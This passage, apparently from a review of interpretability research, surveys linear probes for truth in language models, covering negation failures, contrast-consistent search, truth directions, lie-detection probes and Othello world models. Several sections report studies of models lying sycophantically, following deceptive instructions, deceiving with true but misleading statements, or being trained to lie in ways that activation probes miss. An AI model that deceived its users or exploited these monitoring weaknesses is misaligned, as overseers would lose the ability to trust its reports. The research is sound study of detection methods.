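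| Model's output | 61.8 | 61.8 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 51.1 | 50.4 |
| Linear probe | 62.9 | 62.5 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

The probe beat the model's output in every comparison. Earlier researchers had compared such results to deception, as though the model knew the truth and withheld it. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks, used it only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and made no claim about intent. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. Only CREAK had a significant number, and the probe also made many errors there. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output was unsure. Often the output was confidently wrong while the probe gave a probability near 50%, so the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence better matched how often it was right. In other cases, the probe and the output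 were good at different questions, and averaging them beat the probe alone in four of the six comparisons.

The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had been trained on labelled examples and the model had not. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the original model on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. A probe outperforming a model's outputs is therefore weak evidence that the model has computed an answer it does not output.

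### Newer models

These founding studies used models that are now several generations old, but work from 2025 and 2026 has repeated the basic finding on newer ones and added an explanation of where the direction comes from. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it began to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of what came next. Azaria and Mitchell had guessed at essentially this mechanism. Experiments on pretrained models supported the pattern, though the toy model shows only one way the direction could arise.

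Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For statements about where cities are, including negations and conjunctions, linear probes were almost perfect from the early to middle layers. For arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", a truth direction appeared only much later. Counting statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", gave results like those for simple facts, presumably because checking two facts is enough. With five or six cities, the direction appeared late. This makes sense if a model has to compute the answer before a probe can detect whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and become unreliable when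 judging a statement depends on intermediate results.

Burns and colleagues worried that their method would work only if a model actively evaluates the statement it is reading. Poulis and colleagues found some support for this. Telling the model to assess correctness changed the probes' directions considerably and could make them generalise better to other factual statements.

In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and another linear classifier outperformed small neural networks, so the extra layers in Azaria and Mitchell's classifier were probably unnecessary. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every language model, on every dataset. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) extends the evidence to fourteen small models from six families. It finds a direction without labels, from the differences between paired true and false statements, and uses a permutation test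 to correct for the inflated results that come from reporting only the best layer.

Medical questions provide a test closer to practical use. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the truth direction largely survived changes in register, or style of language, but that negation and switching to a different set of questions caused real failures.

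## Is there one truth direction or several?

Early probes also had the trouble with negation that appeared on medical questions. Adding "not" is about the smallest change that reverses the truth of a sentence, so a probe that detects truth should be able to handle it.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30b, a larger model than the original study used. They also negated some test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows accuracy in percent at three layers, counted back from the last.

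| Tested on | Negations in training | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | None | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts | 550, about companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | None | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | None | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies | Some, about facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

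Guessing would score about 50% on the negated facts. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get the negated version of a fact wrong whenever it had got the original right, and would score about 18%. These probes scored between the two, at 37 to 41%, so they were partly following something that adding "not" doesn't change, perhaps the association between "earth", "orbit" and "sun".

Adding negated company statements to the training data brought the probes' accuracy on negated facts only slightly above chance, even though the training data also included the plain versions of those facts. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not much beyond it. This second test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the 550 negations made up only about 3% of the training statements, and a probe can fit such a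 set well while mostly ignoring "not". Marks and Tegmark trained probes on equal numbers of plain and negated city statements, and those probes did handle negation on other topics.

The other half of the paper is philosophical, and better data wouldn't answer it. Supervised probes need statements that people can label with confidence, so the overlap between truth and common belief in Marks and Tegmark's data is hard to avoid. Mistaken labels make the problem worse. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data labels the claim that humans have five senses as true, and a probe for common belief would fit that label better than a probe for truth.

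Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that a probe's output is the model's belief, even when the output is accurate. Suppose I forecast share prices by asking my uncle, who is always wrong, and reversing his predictions. My forecasts would be accurate and based entirely on his advice, but they wouldn't be his opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for a pattern of activations to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it can be mistaken. Supervised probing conflicts with the third condition, because training on correct labels penalises a probe for reproducing the model's mistakes. They still consider it an empirical question whether language models have beliefs.

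### What a search without labels finds

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels, so it avoids the labelling problem. Levinstein and Herrmann ran it on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The loss was close to zero (0.003 to 0.013), yet accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score CCS can get. The last-layer probe had learned to detect the word "not", giving plain statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04.

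Subtracting each group's mean activation was supposed to rule this out, and for a linear probe it mostly does. Both groups then have the same average score before scores are converted to probabilities, so the probe can't put all of one group above the threshold and all of the other below. But the reported figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can exploit other differences between the groups, such as their spread. The exact figures are therefore weaker evidence about linear CCS, although Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from the other variants they tried.

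Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, made the objection general. Take any yes-no property h of a question, however silly, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h, p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. Every way of sorting the questions into two groups therefore has zero loss. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any CCS probe can be turned into one that has the same loss but any chosen classification.

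These theorems show which probes exist, but not whether a linear probe can express the silly ones or whether training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both texts in each pair. The unsupervised methods sorted the reviews by sentiment without the extra word, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when it was added. Two standard methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, then sorted the reviews by Banana and Shed. So did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, some with 100% accuracy.

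A direction that only detected "Banana" would give both members of a pair the same score and fail the consistency test. To pass, the probe has to give a high score to "positive" with Banana and "negative" with Shed, and a low score to the other two combinations. Chinchilla's activations evidently contain a direction for this pattern, which is a slightly odd thing for a linear probe to find and not something anyone would have put on a list of concepts.

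Real datasets don't have "Banana" appended to their examples, so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler version with a topic-classification task, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without stating her answer. Almost half of the CCS runs learned her answers for texts about companies, while doing fairly well on other topics.

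Since the prompt says that everybody copies Alice, a model that predicts the next words should represent her opinion. The activations still contain the review's sentiment. When plotted, they separate most strongly by Alice's opinion, then by sentiment within each group. The search missed the sentiment because it picks the most prominent feature that fits. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character in the text.

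### A general direction and a polarity direction

By 2024 there was an awkward pair of results. Probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, and probes trained on both worked on both. This could mean that there was one truth direction that was hard to find, or that there were several and a mixed training set caught them all. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are enough. They modelled the activation of a statement about topic i as

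a ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the *polarity* p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The *general* direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The *polarity-sensitive* direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Ordinary least squares estimates both directions.

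Some invented numbers show how this explains the failures. Let t_G = (1,0) and t_P = (0,3), and leave out the topic average.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1,3) | Score along (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P = (1,3). It is perfect on affirmative statements and wrong about every negated one. Yet (1,0) classifies all four correctly. In general, the score of such a probe on a true negated statement is

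(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe's accuracy on negated statements therefore depends on which of the two vectors is longer. If t_G is longer, the probe classifies negated statements correctly. If t_P is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true. If the vectors have the same length, it does no better than chance on negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues tested this on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They used six topics, including city locations, chemical symbols and the home countries of inventors, each in plain and negated form. Across all the statements, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out when fitting the directions, t_P had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones, as expected under their two-direction model.

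They then looked for a third direction. After averaging out everything unrelated to truth, they found that two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance and were almost identical to t_G and t_P (cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", and statements in German, revealed no clear third component. But in the raw activations, the same two components explained only about 10% of the variance. And after they removed the plane spanned by t_G and t_P, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable. The directions that separated these statements failed on other topics, so part of what a probe learns from city statements is specific to cities.

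Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that uses t_G together with a second direction separating affirmative from negated sentences, because the two kinds need different thresholds. On unseen topics it was no better than plain logistic regression (93.9% against 94.6%), but it was much better at telling lies from truthful replies in role-plays. These gave the model a role with or without a reason to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and produced 208 replies. The classifier, trained only on simple facts, classified 94% of the clear cases correctly, against 90.5% for the mean difference, 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The clear cases were only half of the replies, 49 lies and 55 truthful ones. The first author sorted the replies by hand and set aside the other half, mostly because they were ambiguous or fit neither category.

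### The balance shifts with depth

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional plane in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA families, which is why their title includes the word "universal". But their main analysis covered one layer. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer, as part of their nine-task study of cities and arithmetic, and found that layer 12 stands out.

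In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain city statements is almost perfect on other plain city statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated ones, its AUROC is close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means that it ranks nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handles negation well. The strengths of the two directions change in a similar pattern. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, they explain about 33% each, and in later layers t_G explains more than t_P, whose share shrinks. By the formula above, a probe trained on plain statements should rank negated statements backwards at layer 7, perform near chance at layer 12 and recover afterwards, which is roughly what happens.

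The algebra suggests that the early direction, t_P, marks whether a statement would be true without the "not", which is more specific than the surface feature Poulis and colleagues take it for. The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 whenever the city and country don't match. On this reading, the early layers already represent where Paris is, or at least that Paris and France go together, but haven't yet applied the negation. Either way, the two-dimensional plane looks like a stage in the computation, not a fixed property of how models store truth.

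Some kinds of transfer still fail in deeper layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation also separated true from false city statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but a probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The same happened with counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 when there were five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so their truth was linearly readable, but along a different direction. Harder statements are also longer in these datasets, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge, so length may account for part of the drop.

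### Fact, fiction and flattery

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) varies the kind of truth, whereas the statements discussed so far differed in grammar, topic and difficulty. The experiments mainly use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of statement: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical, where the assistant judges whether a described action is wrong. The probe reads the average activation over the assistant's reply.

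Two more datasets are about lying. For *sycophantic lying*, the model first answers a multiple-choice science question on its own. It then gets the question again from a user who claims, for example, a PhD from Berkeley and states a preferred answer. If the model switches from its original answer to the user's, the reply counts as a lie. The matching honest case has the same question and biography, but the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user has asked for false statements, a true one counts as the lie.

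Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four, but they were near chance on the two lying datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the data, it did well on every dataset, about as well as the best probe for each.

The toy table shows how both results can hold at once. The direction (1,0) works for both affirmative and negated statements, but a researcher who had only affirmative statements would find (1,3), because in that data the second coordinate is just as reliable a clue to truth as the first and three times as strong. When (1,3) failed on negations, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the two kinds of truth have nothing in common. A probe picks up every feature that goes along with truth in its training data, including local ones that can make it fail on other data. Failed transfer therefore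 shows that a particular probe isn't general, but leaves open whether a general direction exists.

The reverse inference is also unreliable. Suppose one domain stores truth in the first coordinate and another stores it in the second, and each leaves the other's coordinate at zero. Then a probe along (1,1) classifies both perfectly, though the domains share no truth direction. The probe here has 8,192 weights, enough to combine domain-specific cues in this way, and Ying and colleagues raise the possibility themselves. The more convincing test is to train on all domains but one and see whether the probe works on the one left out, as Bürger and colleagues did for topics.

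The joint probe detects something closer to honesty, as the researchers labelled it, than to literal truth. The labels in the expectation-inverted data run against literal truth, so to succeed on both that data and ordinary statements, the probe has to score a true sentence as honest in one context and dishonest in the other. A probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0 on the inverted data. The single-type probes scored 0.55, so they were hardly detecting literal truth there either. A probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means that it tended to rate true statements as less honest than false ones.

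In the sycophancy experiment, a model that changes its answer after hearing from a professor of physics may be deferring to an expert rather than lying. Llama changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident or right, as we would expect from reasonable deference. Ying and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only confident answers, or only correct ones, and got similar results both ways. This helps but doesn't rule out deference, since even a confident person may give way to a professor.

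### When do two probes agree?

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how far apart two directions are. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between Ying and colleagues' probes it was close to zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. A definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements and a sycophancy probe had 0.60 on definitional ones, but the ordinary cosine hardly differed between these cases.

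The reason is that activations vary a lot along a few directions and barely at all along thousands of others. Ying and colleagues put the effective number of dimensions in their data below 100. A probe's weights along the quiet directions make almost no difference to its scores, but they count fully in the cosine. The *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the test data, it is

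cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / [√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

Take two probes, (1,3) and (1,−3), and test data with variance 100 along the first coordinate, variance 1 along the second and no correlation between them. The ordinary cosine is

(1·1 + 3·(−3)) / (√10 · √10) = −8/10 = −0.8

so the probes look almost opposite. The weighted version is

(100·1·1 + 1·3·(−3)) / (100·1 + 1·9) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

so they nearly agree, because almost all the variation is along the coordinate on which they have the same weight. The answer depends on the data. On the negated statements in the toy table, the same two probes have a weighted cosine of −1, and there one of them does get everything right that the other gets wrong.

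Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The gap was larger in simulations, where R² was at least 0.95 for the weighted cosine and as low as 0.01 for the ordinary one.

The 0.98 is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula works out to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate with its scores will classify it well too. This also means the measure can't be used to predict how a probe will do on a new kind of lie, since computing it takes a second probe trained on labelled examples of that lie, and anyone who has those examples can measure the transfer directly. The result does show that near-zero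 cosines between truth probes for different tasks are very weak evidence that the tasks have separate notions of truth, although they had been used to argue for this.

### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues tested whether general and local directions exist side by side by erasing some directions and checking what was left. They trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another probe on the remainder, and so on. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, each worked across all domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario in which a model hides insider trading. After removing these five, and then further directions shared by groups of domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes still did well on their own domain but were mostly near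 chance on the others.

A second experiment used LEACE to remove whatever a linear probe could use to predict one kind of truth. Probes for that kind fell to chance. Probes for the other kinds stayed near perfect on their own data but stopped transferring to some domains and not others. So between the general direction and the local ones there are directions that only some kinds of truth share, which is the "spectrum" of the title. The local directions also steered factual answers better than the general one. Sycophancy was closer to the other kinds of truth in base models than in chat models.

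The evidence for local directions, which work on only one dataset, is weaker than the evidence for general ones. Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, wrote the five sets of statements, except for the ethical examples, and made the false statements by altering true ones. A local direction may reflect how Gemini falsifies sentences about a particular topic, such as film characters. Ying and colleagues mention the risk of such spurious features. Garg's test, which measures how well the text alone predicts the labels, would help estimate that risk.

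### Instructions and premises

The direction also depends on what comes before the statement. When Poulis and colleagues put an instruction to assess correctness before simple factual statements, they found directions almost perpendicular to those from bare statements. This comparison uses an ordinary cosine, which may exaggerate the difference, but probes trained on bare simple facts also became much less accurate in some layers when tested on simple facts with the instruction. Probes trained with different wordings of the instruction were closely aligned. With an instruction, probes trained on one-step arithmetic separated true and false statements about cities perfectly.

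Schouten and colleagues (2025), as described by Poulis and colleagues, found that putting a premise before a statement can also change how a probe classifies it. This is a defect in a detector of plain fact, but roughly what one would hope for in a model that is supposed to work out what follows from a text.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models judge statements when told to be honest, given a neutral instruction, or told to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the deceptive instruction, and its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell to 10%, from 97% under the neutral prompt. Mistral 7B hardly followed it, and its accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer under all three prompts, best at about layer 14 of Llama and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B.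 Long and colleagues take this to suggest that the model keeps the facts intact and reverses the answer at a late stage.

The experiment used a separate probe for each prompt, and under the deceptive prompt the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth. A probe can therefore predict that answer by detecting the truth and reversing the sign, so high accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents the truth, its planned answer, or both. Distinguishing these possibilities would require training a probe under the honest prompt and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one. If the probe still picks out the true statements, the model has kept the facts in the same form. If its predictions follow the instructed answer instead, the probe was detecting the planned answer.

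Long and colleagues' other evidence doesn't depend on this. They compared the average activations of sparse autoencoder features under different prompts. Honest and neutral prompts produced similar patterns, while the deceptive prompt produced a clearly different one, with sharp shifts around layers 10 to 15 in Llama. So the activations differ when the model is told to deceive, whether or not its representation of the facts changes.

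### What a deception probe detects

This matters to people who want to use a probe as a lie detector. A prominent attempt is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). According to Ying and colleagues, the probe is a logistic regression trained on activations from every token of simple factual claims, and its test scenarios include insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-played lies. Ying and colleagues found that their own probes could also detect deception in most such scenarios. But neither their single-domain probes nor those from earlier work detected sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying. They recommend training on data that is as varied as possible, but not relying on the probe to catch a new kind of lie.

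Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that involves no false statements. For example, a seller asked about termites might mislead a buyer by truthfully answering, "We had an inspector in last year." Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false.

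The largest test so far, *Did you lie*, separates lies induced by a prompt from lies a model was trained to tell. It compares four detectors: a judge that reads the model's written reasoning, a classifier that uses output probabilities, the deception probe from Apollo Research (the group behind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work) and a new activation probe. For prompted lies, all four did better on more capable models. This part covered 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study also used 13 models that had been trained to lie and whose written reasoning showed that they didn't believe what they stated. On these, both activation probes and the output-probability classifier did much worse.

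One possible reason is that a prompt that induces lying leaves its own traces in the activations, like the shifts that Long and colleagues measured, and a probe can use those traces without detecting whether the statement is false. A model trained to lie habitually needs no such prompt. A lie detector would also be most useful for such a model, because people who tell a model to lie already know they have done so.

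## Do language models represent the state of the world behind a text?

Whether a sentence is true often depends on the situation that earlier sentences have set up. If a chest contains only a key and the next sentence is "You pick up the key", a reader can infer that the chest is now empty. A language model needs some way to track such facts if it is to continue the story sensibly. One way is a *world model*, an internal representation of the situation the text describes, though researchers disagree about what else the term should require.

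The best-known experiments use a board game because its state is easy to list in full, which is hard to do for the state of the world behind an ordinary text.

### A board the model never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the current board from a list of moves requires tracking every capture.

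Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from a list of the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move, and nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that start with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

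Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong in the model's best layer, against about 26% on the random network. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

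### Why the labels decide whether the board looks linear

Nanda and colleagues used the same network and changed only the labels for the probe, marking each disc as "mine" (the colour of the player about to move) or "yours". The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6% in the best layer.

A small example shows how relabelling can make such a difference. Suppose the model stores two facts about an occupied square along separate directions. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc's colour is then the product of the two:

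| Disc belongs to | Turn | Activation (m, s) | Colour, m × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | (1, 1) | Black |
| Opponent | Black | (−1, 1) | White |
| Player to move | White | (1, −1) | White |
| Opponent | White | (−1, −1) | Black |

A linear probe can read "mine" from the first coordinate alone, but no linear probe can read the colour. The two black cases have their midpoint at (0,0), and so do the two white cases. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends. If both black cases scored above the threshold and both white cases scored below it, the score at (0,0) would have to be both above and below the threshold, which is impossible.

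Here, a linear probe for colour can at best distinguish empty squares from occupied ones and guess the colour of the occupied ones. About 53% of squares are empty in the positions that Li and colleagues used, so this strategy should score about 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product m × s, which explains why the non-linear probes worked.

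Storing ownership instead of colour lets the model apply the same computation on every turn. As Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the current player and which belong to the opponent. Both studies also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's.

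A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence only about the exact property it was trained to predict. The truth of a negated statement such as "Paris is not in France" is a product of the same kind, because it depends on both whether Paris is in France and whether the statement is negated.

Researchers can also take relabelling too far, since almost any quantity looks linear under a suitable description. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could say that it represents distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly, and in a calculation of gravity the second description might be the natural one. A better guide is to edit the proposed feature and check whether the output changes as expected.

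### Editing the board

Both groups edited the board represented in the model's activations and looked at how the predicted moves changed. In each test, they changed one square, for example from the opponent's disc to the player's own. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they compared these with the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing.

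Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their non-linear probe decoded the new board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model can't have been relying on similar positions from its training data. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

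This board-editing result is some of the best evidence that a model uses a linearly readable concept. To succeed, a push had to make the model predict the particular set of moves that are legal on the edited board, which an arbitrary push would be very unlikely to do. In the truth experiments, a push only had to make the answer "true" more likely.

The board also stays readable after the model has stopped using it. When Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time in an eight-layer model, the edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the linear probe was 99.5% accurate. In a one-layer model, the board was about 90% readable, but editing it didn't change the predicted moves as it should have. This is expected if the edit comes after the only layer, because the only step left is the final scoring of the 60 moves, which is essentially linear, and whether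 a move is legal isn't a linear function of the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of how the model works, in which it first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found that this account is incomplete. They compared the earliest layer at which their probe read every square correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern was the same when they accepted a board that was 90% correct or counted only the squares that make the moves legal.

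A shortcut may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But the model still uses its board representation at that stage, since editing it in positions after move 30 reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model either has several circuits for predicting moves or makes a rough prediction in early layers and refines it using the board in later ones.

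Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, agree that models trained on Othello represent the board, but object to using probes to show it. A probe may rely on spurious correlations, and separate probes for the 64 squares don't show how the squares are arranged relative to one another. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of model on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and looked for linear maps from one model's activations to another's. The maps reached up to 99% accuracy, even when they were learned without matched pairs. This is good evidence that the models learned similar structure, but less direct evidence that the structure is a board, because all the models learned from the same lists of moves.

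Another of Yuan and Søgaard's results is harder to reconcile with an accurate internal board. After training on all the random games, the models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when generating a single move, but the error rate was 2.8 to 6.2% when they generated two in a row. For championship games, it rose from between 3.3 and 13.7% to between 22 and 37%. A legal second move requires only an up-to-date board, not strategy, although Yuan and Søgaard treat it as a test of longer-term planning.

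### Stories in which things change

A year before the Othello work, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for the state of the world in models of ordinary English. They used two kinds of text about small, closed worlds. *Alchemy* texts list the contents of some beakers, then give human-written instructions to pour, mix or drain them. *TextWorld* texts come from computer-generated adventure games with rooms, containers and objects, much like the example of the key and the chest.

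They fine-tuned two pretrained models, BART and T5, to continue these texts. They then froze the models and trained linear probes to classify propositions such as "the chest is empty" as true, false or, in TextWorld, still undetermined. The probe received the model's encoding of the proposition and its activations at a mention of the object. For a beaker, this mention was the phrase at the start of the text that gives its original contents. BART and T5 encode a text in both directions, so the activations at that phrase can reflect instructions that come later.

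The table gives the percentage of single entities, and of complete states, for which the probe got every proposition right.

| | Alchemy, entity | Alchemy, state | TextWorld, entity | TextWorld, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming no change | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| No language model | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

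The probes did better than a baseline that assumes nothing has changed, so they recovered some of the changes that the texts only imply. In Alchemy, though, the probe beat that baseline by only about 12 points and almost never got every beaker right, whereas probes in Othello recovered the board almost perfectly.

Most of what the probes found came from pretraining on ordinary text. T5 scored 74.1% on Alchemy entities without fine-tuning, while a model trained only on the Alchemy texts did no better than one with random weights. Li, Nye and Andreas also report that editing the representations predictably changed the text the models generated.

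In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. But a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above", whereas no word in the story indicates that the chest is empty.

Tehenan and colleagues also compared the vector for "diagonally above and left" with the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left", expecting the two to be close. In layer 24, their cosine similarity was 0.41 in the full activation space and above 0.99 after projection onto a few principal components. The projection keeps only the directions in which the relations differ most, so it probably accounts for some of the higher similarity. They also report interventions as evidence that the model uses these directions.

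### Places and dates

Language models also learn lasting facts about the world, such as where cities are and when people lived. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract these facts from base Llama-2 models. They gave the models newspaper headlines and the names of places, people and works, and saved the activation at the last token of each. They then fitted linear regressions to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations.

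They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. They also used *proximity error*, which is the fraction of other names whose predicted positions are closer to a name's true location than its own prediction is. Chance is 0.5. The table gives the proximity error first with a random split and then with a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year left out of the training data.

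| Dataset | Names | R², 7B | R², 70B | Error, 70B | Error with group held out, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
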